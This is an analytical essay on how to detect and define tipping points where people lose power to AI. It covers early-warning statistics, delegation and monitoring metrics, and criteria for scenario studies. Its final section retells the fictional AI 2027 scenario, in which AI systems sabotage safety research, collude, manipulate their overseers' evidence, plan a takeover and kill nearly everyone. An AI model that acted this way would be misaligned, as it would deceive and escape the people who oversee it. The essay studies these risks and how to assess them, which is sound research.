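As a system approaches some tipping points, it recovers more and more slowly from small shocks, because the forces that restore it weaken before they vanish. Researchers call this critical slowing down. If the recovery rate is k, a fraction e^(−kt) of the shock remains after time t. After one time step, 37% of the shock remains if k is 1 per step, and 90% remains if k is 0.1.

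New shocks usually arrive before the effects of old ones have faded, so researchers rarely see one clean recovery. Instead, they measure the correlation between successive observations and their variance. The correlation is e^(−k), where k is the recovery rate, so it rises from 0.37 to 0.90 when k falls from 1 to 0.1. If small random shocks of strength σ arrive continuously, the variance is σ²/(2k), so the same fall in k makes it ten times as large. The variance grows because the effects of each shock last longer and accumulate, even though the shocks are no bigger.

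Fang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions*, derive the recovery rate for the one-variable model of tipping. At a stable state x, it is 3x² − 1. For the human-led state, this gives:

| Pressure to delegate, a | Recovery rate | Time for half of a small shock to fade |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.35 |
| 0.3 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| 0.38 | 0.19 | 3.7 |
| About 0.385 | 0 | Never |

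Recovery slows mostly near the tipping point. When the pressure reaches 0.3, more than three-quarters of the way there, recovery still takes only a little over twice as long as at the start. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) reports that in systems with many variables, the usual signals may come even later, appearing only very close to the tipping point.

### When the signals fail

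The method assumes that a system stays near its stable state while conditions change slowly. Fang and colleagues point out that this assumption fails when a large random shock causes the tipping, or when conditions change too fast for the system to follow. In the port example, the traffic controllers might have recovered from every small disruption as quickly as ever until the epidemic.

False alarms are also possible. *Ruelle–Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems* (2026) cites work showing that some warnings precede changes that aren't tipping points, and that related shocks can look like slowing down. For example, if difficult tax cases arrive in clusters, bad weeks will tend to follow one another even if the auditors are coping as well as before.

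*Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (2025) includes models of linked systems in which one system tips after a warning and sets off a second that tips without one. Researchers can also adjust their methods until they detect past tipping points accurately and still get future ones wrong, according to the paper.

A field test published in November 2026 shows how much these difficulties matter in practice. In *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) studied temperature records from ten honeybee colonies in northern Italy. Five had heavy mite infestations and collapsed, while the other five received treatment and survived. The researchers scored each signal by the chance that it would rank a random collapsing colony as more at risk than a random survivor, so random guessing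 would score 0.5.

Rising variance scored 0.32 on daily averages and 0.53 on readings taken every 20 minutes. Rising correlation scored 0.48 and 0.38. A simple fall in average temperature did better, scoring 0.57 and 0.66. These scores are imprecise because there were so few colonies, but the signals often rose in healthy hives too, which is a serious flaw in a warning sign. Detecting the signals also required long records. In simulated colonies, a year of data never produced a lasting, statistically significant signal, and even frequent measurements needed about 1,600 days to produce one.

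Temperature was also an imperfect guide to a colony's strength, because it stayed stable in some hives while the number of bees fell. Similarly, an office that uses AI could close as many cases as ever each week while its human staff lost the ability to handle them, and managers who looked only at the number of closed cases would miss the decline.

### Detectors trained on simulated collapses

Machine learning may predict tipping points better than any single statistic. Sevinchan, Roesch and colleagues (2026), in *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems*, trained a detector called TipPFN on about a million simulated examples. It estimates how far a system is from tipping and can compare the system with earlier records of the same kind, if researchers have any. The table uses the same scale as the bee study.

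| Test | No earlier record | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over 15 datasets, mostly simulated | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Extinction of water fleas | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Simulated Atlantic circulation under fast change | 0.26 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| A noisy laboratory experiment | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

TipPFN improves on rising variance, which averaged 0.57 on the same datasets. These averages are probably somewhat too high, since the developers tested their own detector and reported each method's best overall settings. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) describes machine learning as promising for changes that come too fast for the classical signals. In the simulated Atlantic, though, TipPFN did much worse than chance until it had an earlier record for comparison.

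That severely limits anyone who wants to forecast a loss of human power to AI, because we have no records of countries that went through one. Simulated records can substitute for real ones, and they worked well for the water fleas. But biologists understand how water fleas breed and die much better than anyone understands how ministries come to depend on software.

### What to observe in people and AI

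Critical slowing down is about how quickly a system returns to its usual state. In a domain that people still run, the closest equivalent is how quickly they take work back after a temporary surge in delegation. Suppose a tax authority gives AI an extra 10% of its cases during the January rush. If the extra share has shrunk to 3.7% a week after the rush ends, the recovery rate is 1 per week. If it is still 9%, the rate is about 0.1. A fall in the rate from 1 to 0.1 over several years would be a warning, unless the authority had decided to give AI more cases permanently. Analysts would therefore have to track the level at which the share settles, as well as how long it takes to get there.

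**An AI outage** is a shock in the opposite direction, and it tests whether people can manage without the system. A hospital could record how long its staff take to get back to 90% of normal operations, without extra mistakes, after the scheduling software fails. If that time grew from two hours to three days over a few years, managers would have good reason to worry. Recovery time comes closer to measuring power than the tax example does, because it shows part of what people could still achieve if the AI stopped cooperating. Real outages are too rare and varied to compare easily, so the hospital would need regular drills, including some on busy days.

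When people overrule AI advice less often, the AI may be making fewer mistakes, or people may be catching a smaller share of them. Both can happen at once. Suppose an AI makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 recommendations, and staff overrule it 40 times and are right in 30 of them. The next year, a better version makes 10 mistakes, and staff overrule it 6 times and are right in 3. The fall from 40 to 6 could be good news, because there is less to correct, but the fall in the share of mistakes caught, from 60% to 30%, is worrying. To calculate that share, an employer must know which recommendations were wrong, perhaps by planting some errors on purpose.

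Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports figures Anthropic has published on how often its systems stop AI agents. In August 2026, an automated monitor analysed more than a billion decisions by the company's agents and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000. A second automated system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks and passed about 50 of them to people, very roughly one case for every 4.5 million decisions. That count leaves out whatever engineers notice while supervising their own agents. Because software, not people, blocked the 21,000 decisions, outsiders would also need to know how many harmful actions both monitors missed, and how often staff caught them, to judge whether people can still correct the agents.

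The **disruption from switching a system off** reflects both how useful the system is and how much people depend on it. Losing electricity would be ruinous for any modern city, even though electricity doesn't control the city's residents. Comparing the disruption in the first week with the disruption six months later would help. If it falls as people relearn the work or find another supplier, they have kept much of their power. If it stays high, they may have lost some of it. OpenAI's 11-day suspension of its frontier models in September 2026 was a chance to measure the short-term disruption by comparing how much its researchers achieved before and during the pause.

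### How much work AI does

The figures that attract the most attention count work that AI already does. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged into its shared codebase in May. State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* (2026) corrected a widely shared post that had misreported this share of code as a share of staff.

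Anthropic's risk report in August said that Claude wrote a "large majority" of merged code, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The report also said that AI had made the company's research significantly faster, but probably not twice as fast. Yet the number of lines merged per engineer per day had risen about eightfold since 2024, so lines of code are evidently a poor measure even of AI's contribution to research.

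The share of code that Claude writes measures delegation, and we would learn little about power from a rise from 80% to 95%. People at Anthropic still review code, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that this review has become the bottleneck. That is mildly reassuring because it means people are still checking, but it also gives the company a reason to check less. It would be more informative to know what share of Claude's serious errors human reviewers catch, and how long engineers would need to repair a major fault without Claude.

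Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is a broader measure of delegation. On this index, the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude either leads or "collaborates" on more than 90% of the work, where "collaborates" means doing large parts of a task under close direction. Raj notes in *AI is now building AI* that Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

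To build the index, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its records for July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). The two models might make the same errors about what counts as leading. The steep rise may also be partly due to the scale. If most tasks were already just below the line between collaborating and leading, a modest improvement in Claude could move a quarter of them across it.

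Outsiders may soon be able to check whether Anthropic's teams still have a real choice about using Claude. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to embed independent evaluators with access comparable to its employees'. The evaluators could ask a few teams to work without Claude for a month and record what happened to their research. A team that slowed down but kept going would still have a real choice, whatever the value of the index. Any work rated as fully autonomous would also be significant, because nobody could overrule Claude while it was happening.

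Delegation to AI doesn't always rise. Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) reported in February 2025 that, in the first survey of how people used Claude, users mostly worked with the model instead of handing it whole tasks. Handing over whole tasks later became the more common use, but by November 2025 collaboration was ahead again, with Anthropic classifying 52% of conversations on Claude.ai as collaboration and 45% as automation. The company had changed the product in the meantime, so the reversal may reflect new features more than any wish to stay in charge. Still, it shows that this kind of delegation had not become self-sustaining by then.

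### How long a task AI can finish

METR's time horizon measures capability by the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is how long a skilled person would need. METR's January 2026 table gave 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A later correction lowered recent values by up to a fifth. For the later Claude Mythos Preview, METR reported "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what its tasks can measure. Without longer tasks, an evaluator would see little further rise even if models kept improving.

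A longer time horizon becomes relevant to power when it exceeds the interval between effective checks, though it gives an AI system no authority. If a manager reviews an agent's work every evening, an agent that can reliably finish only one-hour tasks will probably get stuck or make an obvious mistake before it achieves anything large that she didn't want. An agent that can finish a week's human work, perhaps in a few hours, could complete an unauthorised project before she looked. A horizon measured at a 50% success rate is only a rough guide to this danger, because an agent that needed to stay undetected might get only one attempt.

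### Whether AI progress sustains itself

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimated whether the feedback from AI to AI research was strong enough to make progress accelerate without any growth in human staff or in the computing power used for training. In their model, it is strong enough when

r × e × c > 1

Here r is the return to research, e is how much a more capable AI raises research effort, and c is how much better algorithms raise capability. The paper sets r at 1 because the efficiency of algorithms and the resources devoted to research have both roughly tripled each year. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Making algorithms about 2.7 times as efficient adds 6.5 points to the index, so c is 6.5. Therefore e must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional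 point on the index would have to make research about 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure at 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. Staff at Anthropic later said that Claude Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. A 9% increase for each of the 16 points compounds to about the same amount. With the 9% estimate, the three terms multiply to about 0.6, so the researchers conclude that the feedback isn't yet self-sustaining, though it seems to be getting stronger.

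The conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. In one cited estimate, algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, instead of three times. Changing only this figure would make r 2.1 and lower the required gain to about 7% per point, below the 9% used in the comparison. The 9% is also an average. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight points, the recent gain would be about 19% per point, well above the threshold.

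Other evidence suggests that 9% is too high. The fourfold figure comes from employees' impressions, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely an overestimate. If research is less than twice as fast, as Anthropic's August report says, the average gain over 16 points is below about 4.5%, short of even the lower threshold. The evidence therefore favors "not yet", but the margin is too uncertain to rely on for long. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers in 64% of comparisons, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish what they spend on staff, experiments and running AI for research. These figures would narrow the range considerably.

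Even a value above 1 might not last. If AI improved only one of two processes needed to train a model, the other would eventually hold back progress, and a process that already runs at 50% efficiency can only double. The loop's speed matters as well as its strength, and *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes the delay before a better model starts to improve research. A strong loop that took three years to complete might give governments more time than a weaker one that took three months.

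The estimate is about how fast capability grows, so a company could pass the threshold and still be able to halt every training run. People could also lose control well before the feedback became self-sustaining. The financial regulator in the earlier example would fall behind if new generations of AI came quickly, even if the only reason was that companies kept buying more chips.

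## What a scenario study must show

Today's data show how much work people hand to AI, but not whether a loss of power to AI would sustain itself, and no country has been through such a loss. Many researchers therefore use scenario studies, in which they work out what could follow from stated assumptions and usually compare several outcomes. They can determine whether a series of events would be a tipping point and what conditions those events would require, but they can't show that the events will happen.

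### Stories, combinations, games and simulations

Crawford's *A Comprehensive Scenario Intervention Typology* credits modern scenario planning mainly to Herman Kahn, who worked at the RAND Corporation from 1948, and Pierre Wack, who worked at Royal Dutch Shell in the 1970s. It adopts Spaniol and Rowland's definition of scenarios as plausible stories about the future that come in sets, so that readers can compare them as alternatives. A single story doesn't meet this definition, and it is also a poor way to study turning points because readers can't see what would have happened otherwise.

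Written narratives are still useful for showing how one event leads to another. *What 2026 Looks Like*, which Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, follows one timeline year by year. An author who has to say what happens each year and who decides it will notice missing steps that a general argument can hide. But each added step makes the whole story less likely. If a story needs ten events and each has a 90% chance of following from the last, the chance of all ten is about 35%. A tipping point can still be likely if many different routes lead to the same lasting state, so a narrative should say which of its events could have gone differently without changing the ending.

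The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, started from **combinations of assumptions** instead of a plot. Its researchers listed 25 developments that could affect major decisions about AI and kept nine that seemed fairly independent of one another, such as whether AI speeds up AI research at least threefold. Each development either happens or doesn't, which gives 512 combinations. They discarded those they judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten storylines. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents the result as five scenarios with two endings each and gives no probabilities.

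Scenario studies are good at showing where possible futures diverge. The scenario "The Plateau" has two endings, which split after a leading company finishes a huge training run in 2027. In one, the new system is barely better than the last and investors lose interest. In the other, the training run succeeds, a rival openly releases a similar model, and hackers remove its safeguards.

However, yes-or-no assumptions can't contain a threshold value, and the choice of assumptions limits what the combinations can show. None of the nine assumptions covers people's ability to overrule AI. The researchers left out job losses and rapid adoption because they saw them as consequences of other developments, and public backlash because they saw it as a cause of others. Dependence on AI and resistance to it therefore appear only when somebody writes them into a story. The researchers also ruled out a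 US-China arms race without automated AI research, which removes 128 of the 512 combinations. That may be sensible, but it may also leave out a relevant case, because armies could hand decisions to AI during such a race even if people still did all the research.

In **role-played exercises**, the people playing each side decide how it reacts. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 games of Intelligence Rising, in which players represent governments and technology companies racing to build advanced AI. Several teams often reached advanced AI at about the same time. Races also tended to split the players into national blocs, and the losing bloc often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. This suggests that one side's approaching victory can provoke an attack, a turning point that an author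 working alone might miss.

The evidence is weaker than the number of games suggests. It comes from structured interviews with three facilitators about almost 200 hours of play, so "often" isn't based on a count. The game is also meant to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, which may influence how people play it. The players represent governments and companies, so the game is better at showing power moving between groups of people than from people to AI. The organisers could learn more about turning points by giving twenty groups the same situation, changing one fact for half of them and comparing the results.

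Simulations can run the same situation thousands of times and calculate a threshold to several decimal places, but only the threshold implied by their equations. The UK government's *Futures Toolkit* notes that analysts can vary a model's assumptions about things like economic growth, but that the model still rests on fixed assumptions about how the whole system works. It therefore becomes less reliable over longer periods. This is a serious limitation here because a lasting shift of power would change how the system works. RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, recommends combining stories with numbers where possible. For AI, a story could explain why officials stop checking a system, and a simulation could test whether those reasons are enough to produce a tipping point.

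### How researchers test past cases

None of these methods includes a rule for recognising a tipping point. Jedlička identifies many social reactions that could lead to different futures for AI, but acknowledges that he gives no systematic way to build scenarios from them. Researchers who study past changes in societies and ecosystems have gone further.

One team developed its procedure by studying Flint, Michigan. In April 2014 an unelected emergency manager switched the city's water supply to the Flint River. The city didn't treat the water properly, and residents were exposed to lead. People often call the crisis a tipping point, so the researchers asked whether it had tipped the city's food system. They turned what they learned into seven principles:

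1. Choose a case because it might be a tipping point, not because the change was welcome.
2. Set the system's boundaries and describe it before and after the change.
3. Pick three to five variables to follow.
4. Look for abrupt change in them.
5. Check whether the system as a whole reorganised.
6. Look for feedback that drove the change, or that prevented it.
7. If the system did change, ask how hard it would be to reverse.

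In Flint, the share of people who could reliably get enough food hardly changed, even though supplies from the local food bank rose by 326% between 2016 and 2018 and charities that had competed for money began to work together. Most of the increase was bottled water, and supplies returned to their earlier level in 2019. The researchers also looked for a reinforcing loop but found only chains of events. For example, the crisis made residents more aware that fresh vegetables could reduce the harm from lead, but the researchers found no sign that this led to better diets, let alone that better diets led to further change.

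Researchers studying Flint's food system concluded that it had not tipped. They couldn't tell whether there was no feedback loop or they had failed to find one. Their food security figures also covered the whole county, and only 24% of its residents live in Flint, so the figures could have hidden a change within the city. Even so, the researchers looked for a tipping point and reported none, which shows that the procedure can give a negative answer.

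Whether a system tips, who could prevent it and which of its states are desirable all depend on the period and the parts of the system that researchers include. *To tip or not to tip* therefore proposes a six-step procedure built around these boundaries, the "Window of Tipping Point Analysis", and applies it to a mathematical model, the Baltic Sea and the Humboldt Current off South America.

The period a study covers and the variable it measures can both affect what it concludes about an abrupt change. Mollmann (2021) searched decades of records on western Baltic cod for such changes and found four distinct periods, with the stock collapsed in the second and the fourth. A researcher whose records ended in the second period might have reported a permanent collapse. The number of young fish relative to adults always changed abruptly before the size of the adult stock did, so a researcher who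 tracked only the adult stock would have dated every shift too late.

### Seven criteria

A scenario study of AI needs similar tests, and some extra ones because it concerns power. In the table, "proposal" marks a requirement that goes beyond the published procedures, so there is less experience with using it.

| Criterion | What the study must state | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Domain and measure | Which decisions it covers and how to measure power over them | Flint and Window procedures; measuring power is a proposal |
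| Two lasting states | What was stable before the change and what is stable after it | Flint principles |
| Threshold variable | What has to pass which value | Published definitions of tipping |
| Dominant loop | Which feedback drives the change and why opposing forces don't stop it | Flint principles |
| Counterfactual | A small change that alters the ending just before the point but not just after it | Proposal |
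| Persistence | How long the new state lasts and what reversing it would cost | Flint and Window procedures |
| AI holds the power | Why no small group of people controls the outcome through AI | Proposal |

Suppose a scenario is about bail in an imaginary country. In 2030, judges decide whether people accused of crimes wait for trial at home or in jail, and an AI system advises them. By 2040, the system makes nearly every decision.

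A scenario's author has to define the domain and the measure before writing the story. Otherwise, she could finish it and then pick whichever figure moved most. For example, she could choose bail decisions and measure the share of deliberately planted errors that judges notice and reverse. "AI now runs the justice system" would be too vague. The measure should also be one that courts could record regularly. Global Tipping Points' *Early warning signals in social-ecological systems* (2023) warns that data on social systems are hard to find and need to be frequent enough to reveal how a system changes.

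A scenario study must also show **two lasting states**, because a surge in the use of AI may be temporary. The scenario meets this requirement if judges catch about 80% of the errors every year until 2032, even during a large backlog of cases, and about 10% every year after 2037. It fails if the share falls by four percentage points every year, because no level is ever stable.

The **threshold variable** explains why the change happens when it does. It could be the number of bail cases each judge hears in a year, with judges losing the ability to recognise errors once they hear fewer than sixty. The threshold could depend, for example, on how well the country trains its judges. A scenario fails if its only explanation is that the courts "became too dependent", because that describes the result without giving a cause.

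A **reinforcing loop** has to carry the change further once it starts. The loop here resembles the one at the tax authority. Judges who hear fewer cases make more mistakes, so they lose still more cases to the AI. Suppose every 100 cases handed over lead to another 130 through this loop, and defence lawyers bring 20 of those back before a judge. The net gain is 1.1, so the change sustains itself. If the lawyers brought back 50, the gain would be 0.8 and the change would die out. A scenario that leaves out the lawyers fails even if its loop is plausible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) applies a similar standard to arguments about extinction, which have to explain why every barrier would fail, including people's efforts to intervene and adapt.

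The **counterfactual** tests the threshold and the loop together. The bail scenario passes if a rule giving each judge ten more cases a year would have kept the judges in charge in 2033 but made no lasting difference in 2035. It fails if the rule would have worked equally well in both years, or in neither. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models under researchers' direction, calls for forecasts that show how different decisions would change the outcome. A counterfactual does this for one decision at two dates.

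The author must also say how large the change is. In the one-variable model of tipping, suppose the pressure to delegate jumps to 0.4. Cutting it slightly, to 0.38, keeps people in charge if done 11 units of time after the jump, but not 12. Removing the pressure entirely works until about 17. A study that didn't specify the size of the change could therefore put the point of no return at either time.

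To show **persistence**, a study must state how long the change lasts, because almost any change can be undone eventually. In a scenario about courts, for example, judges might still catch only 10% of the errors five years after AI returns to its 2030 price, and training enough new judges might take eight years. If the scenario ends a month after the AI system takes over, readers can't tell whether the courts have tipped or are only temporarily dependent on AI, as Flint was on bottled water.

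Finally, the author has to check **who holds the power**, which depends on whether anyone can still overrule the AI system. The scenario passes if the justice minister, the judges and the company that supplies the system all want it to release a certain defendant, and none of them can make it do so. The scenario fails if the company's chief executive can quietly change whom the system sends to jail.

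### Which criteria are necessary

Any claim about a tipping point must show two lasting states, a threshold, a dominant loop and persistence. A claim about the balance of power between people and AI must also specify the domain and measure, and give evidence that AI holds the power. A scenario that fails only this last criterion may still describe a tipping point, and perhaps a disaster, but one in which power has moved from some people to others. For a shift back towards people, a study must show that people could now overrule the AI system, instead of evidence that AI holds the power.

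A scenario study should test a claimed tipping point with a counterfactual, since its author can change an event and rewrite what follows. The test isn't part of the definition of a tipping point, because historians can't rerun the past and requiring it would exclude nearly all past events. If the scenario involves chance, the change may alter only the odds of an outcome. In a simulation, for example, a rule might keep judges in charge in 70 of 100 runs if it took effect in 2033, but in 10 of 100 if it took effect in 2035.

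Passing the counterfactual test is not enough to show a tipping point, which also requires feedback. For example, a candidate can be kept out of an election because her papers arrived a minute late, but no feedback is involved.

The author also doesn't need to establish exactly how difficult reversal would be, as long as they show that the courts wouldn't return to their earlier state by themselves. The list deliberately omits abruptness. The Flint researchers require it, but, as with the rival definitions of tipping, that would rule out gradual disempowerment from the start.

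### Varying the assumptions

A scenario that meets all seven criteria can stop meeting them if its numbers change slightly. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent teams challenge the main assumptions of influential AI forecasts and test how sensitive the results are to them. Scenario authors can start doing this themselves.

The earlier loop between the economy and the state had a gain of 1.2, because automating 1% of jobs moved 0.8% of tax revenue, and each 1% of revenue moved led to the automation of another 1.5% of jobs. The table shows what happens if either number is 20% lower or higher.

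| Revenue moved per 1% of jobs | Further jobs automated: 1.2% | 1.5% | 1.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64% | 0.77 | 0.96 | 1.15 |
| 0.8% | 0.96 | 1.20 | 1.44 |
| 0.96% | 1.15 | 1.44 | 1.73 |

The change sustains itself in six of the nine versions, but this doesn't mean a tipping point is two-thirds likely, because nobody knows whether the nine are equally probable. The results show that a fairly small error in both numbers could remove the tipping point, so an author who reported only the gain of 1.2 would sound much too confident. Changing one number at a time would reveal less, since the lowest gain appears only when both are low.

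Assumptions about how people behave are harder to vary, but they may matter more. The bail scenario could have one version in which the lawyers go on strike and another in which a newspaper exposes a wrongful imprisonment. If judges stay in charge in either version, the tipping point depends on that event not happening, and the study should report this.

### Asking other readers to mark the point

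If a scenario contains a clear tipping point, people who didn't write it should be able to find it. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* includes research on how the public perceived the UK government's five AI scenarios, but these reactions don't show whether readers agree on where a tipping point occurs. To test this, the author could divide the scenario into 50 numbered passages, remove headings and phrases such as "point of no return", and ask two readers to mark the five passages where the change becomes self-sustaining.

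Simple agreement would be misleading, because each reader leaves 45 passages unmarked and they will agree about most of those by luck. If both marked five passages at random, the chance that they would agree about any one passage would be

0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82

Cohen's kappa, a standard measure in research of this kind, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

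It is 1 when readers agree completely and 0 when they do no better than chance.

| Passages both readers marked | Passages only one marked | Observed agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 92% | 0.56 |
| 1 | 8 | 84% | 0.11 |

Agreement of 84% is barely better than guessing here. Each reader made only five marks, so the 0.56 result is also imprecise. A real study would need more readers, several scenarios, and a rule set beforehand for whether marking neighbouring passages counts as agreement.

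Readers may agree on where a tipping point falls only because they share the same beliefs about AI. The people who write AI scenarios form a small circle. Kokotajlo, for example, advised the Centre for Future Generations on its scenarios and gave feedback on the RAND report. Some of the readers should therefore be judges or court clerks who have no opinion about superintelligence. They should also receive a version of the story without the loop, in which judges lose cases to AI only because it gets cheaper every year. If they mark a tipping point in that version just as confidently, they are responding to the gloomy tone and not to the loop.

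### Finding only what the author put in

A scenario can pass all of these tests with an invented feedback loop that has a gain of 1.1. Such a scenario would show that its assumptions are enough to produce a tipping point, but not that they are true. Simulations have the same limitation, however many times they are run. This is a good reason not to count published scenarios that end in a loss of control as evidence that control will be lost.

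But working through assumptions can produce surprises, particularly when other people take part. Researchers at the Centre for Future Generations first assumed that a US-China arms race would end in open conflict. Outside experts suggested that it might instead lead to a long stand-off, and the final version includes both endings. An author can invite this kind of correction by stopping her story in 2032 and asking several groups, who don't know what she expects, to continue it. If most of the groups write that the courts simply hire more judges, her loop is probably weaker than she thought.

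A scenario study can take its numbers from evidence outside the story. Sarma and colleagues point out that AI forecasting research has few predictions that anyone has been able to check against events, and a scenario set in 2040 won't add any for years. But some of its individual assumptions can be tested now. If the scenario assumes that judges miss errors once they hear fewer than sixty bail cases a year, a court service could plant errors in the files of busy and less busy judges this winter and compare how many each group catches.

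## The criteria applied to four scenarios and one real incident

The bail scenario can meet every criterion because its author is free to add whatever is missing. Published scenarios are a harder test because they were written to forecast AI progress, prepare officials for a crisis or explain a neglected kind of risk, not to demonstrate a tipping point in power. If one fails a criterion, that may only be because it was written for another purpose. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is an even harder test because nobody could adjust the events to fit the criteria.

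### AI 2027: two endings from one vote

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which uses AI to speed up its own AI research. The authors drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They set the story in 2027 because they thought that was the single most likely year for these events, although their median forecasts were somewhat later.

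By September 2027 OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of a system called Agent-4, each better at AI research than any person and thinking about 50 times as fast. Agent-4 wants to keep doing research and gaining influence, and it secretly plans to make its successor loyal to itself. Its overseers notice that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some safety research, as if they had been using some of their ability to sabotage the work. Probes of its internal activity also keep detecting thoughts about deception and takeover. None of this is proof, and a Chinese rival, DeepCent, is only two months behind.

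A whistleblower tells the New York Times, and the government sets up a committee of officials and company leaders to oversee OpenBrain. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other.

| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2027 | Agent-4 keeps working after superficial fixes and designs Agent-5 | OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds a weaker system whose reasoning people can read |
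| Mid-2028 | Agent-5 runs OpenBrain's computers almost unsupervised | The superhuman Safer-4 answers to a committee of 10 to 20 executives and officials |
| 2030 | An AI system kills nearly everyone | People live in luxury under a world government that the United States controls |

The story is identical up to the vote, so the vote is the branch point. It isn't the tipping point, because people could still defeat Agent-4 in October, as the slowdown ending shows. In that ending, OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory through which the copies coordinate, and researchers question isolated copies until they contradict one another. The company then has enough evidence to shut the system down. People have the same power at that point in the ending that leads to extinction, but they choose not to use it.

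The vote also does not sustain itself. If two members of the majority had changed their minds a week later, the committee could have reversed it. Like the founder's purchase of two company votes, the vote is a threshold with enormous consequences, but any tipping point has to come later.

In the race ending, a reinforcing loop starts in November, when OpenBrain begins to use Agent-5. Agent-5 shapes the evidence that reaches the committee, so the committee trusts it more and gives it more autonomy, which lets it shape even more of the evidence. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain why most of the opposing forces fail. The older monitoring systems can't keep up with Agent-5, and Agent-4 is colluding with it. China offers large concessions in return for a pause, but the president sees no reason to stop while he is winning. They explain less fully why the public fails to stop the loop. The public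 mostly favours negotiations in November, and by the holidays it is enjoying a wave of new apps.

AI 2027 describes December 2027 as probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of controlling their future. Agent-5 could attempt an open coup then, but it holds back because people could probably still unplug it. By mid-2028 officials accept nearly all its recommendations and the monitoring no longer works. On this account, power tips around the turn of the year, more than two months after the vote.

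There is also a case for placing the tipping point in November. A right to overrule an AI system is real only if people can notice that something is wrong, and the committee lost most of that ability once Agent-5 controlled its evidence. It could still have unplugged Agent-5 out of general caution, but it was unlikely to discover the plot. Most people learn that they have lost power only in mid-2030, when the AI systems' joint successor releases biological weapons.

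The race ending clearly meets the criteria of persistence and of AI holding the power, and it has a dominant loop. It lacks a threshold variable, though, despite its many numbers. Readers learn that Agent-4 speeds up algorithmic progress about fiftyfold, but not how high that figure, or any other, had to rise before people could no longer recover. The chance that an order to unplug Agent-5 would succeed might have been a suitable variable if the story had included monthly estimates of it. The story also has only one of the two required lasting states. AI rule lasts, but human oversight had been weakening with each new model, so there was no steady state before the change.

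The two endings provide a counterfactual test of only one side of the tipping point. A different vote in October leads to a different ending. Showing that power had tipped by January would require a third version in which the committee votes to slow down in, say, February 2028 and still loses.

*AI 2027*'s slowdown ending differs in more than the vote. OpenBrain also brings in dozens of outside researchers, their new safety methods work, and the president gives OpenBrain most of the computing power of its five closest American rivals. Kokotajlo and colleagues found this ending harder to write because they were trying to reach a good outcome from a difficult starting position. Replying to a reader's objection, one of them suggested that the committee might succeed in locking Agent-4 out if, for example, Agent-4 were much better at research than at company politics, or if the committee acted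 before Agent-4 heard of the decision. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario from the same group, departs from the original at Agent-4's shutdown and gives OpenBrain two strong American competitors only a month behind. The shutdown could evidently go differently even after a vote for caution.

The slowdown ending fails the last criterion, at least in the United States, because the committee controls the AI systems. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing the same team's *AI 2040: Plan A*, describe the endings of *AI 2027* as human extinction or "an irreversible concentration of power". In China, however, DeepCent's misaligned system secretly betrays the government in return for a share of the resources in space, and in 2030 the AI systems on both sides help to overthrow that government. China's leaders lose power through a system they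 believed was loyal, though much of that power goes to Americans. The two countries also install a jointly designed AI that puts enforcing their treaty above any later order or retraining. So even in the hopeful ending, people give up the ability to overrule AI in one domain, and a study that gave the whole world a single score would miss this.

### Losing with the servers off

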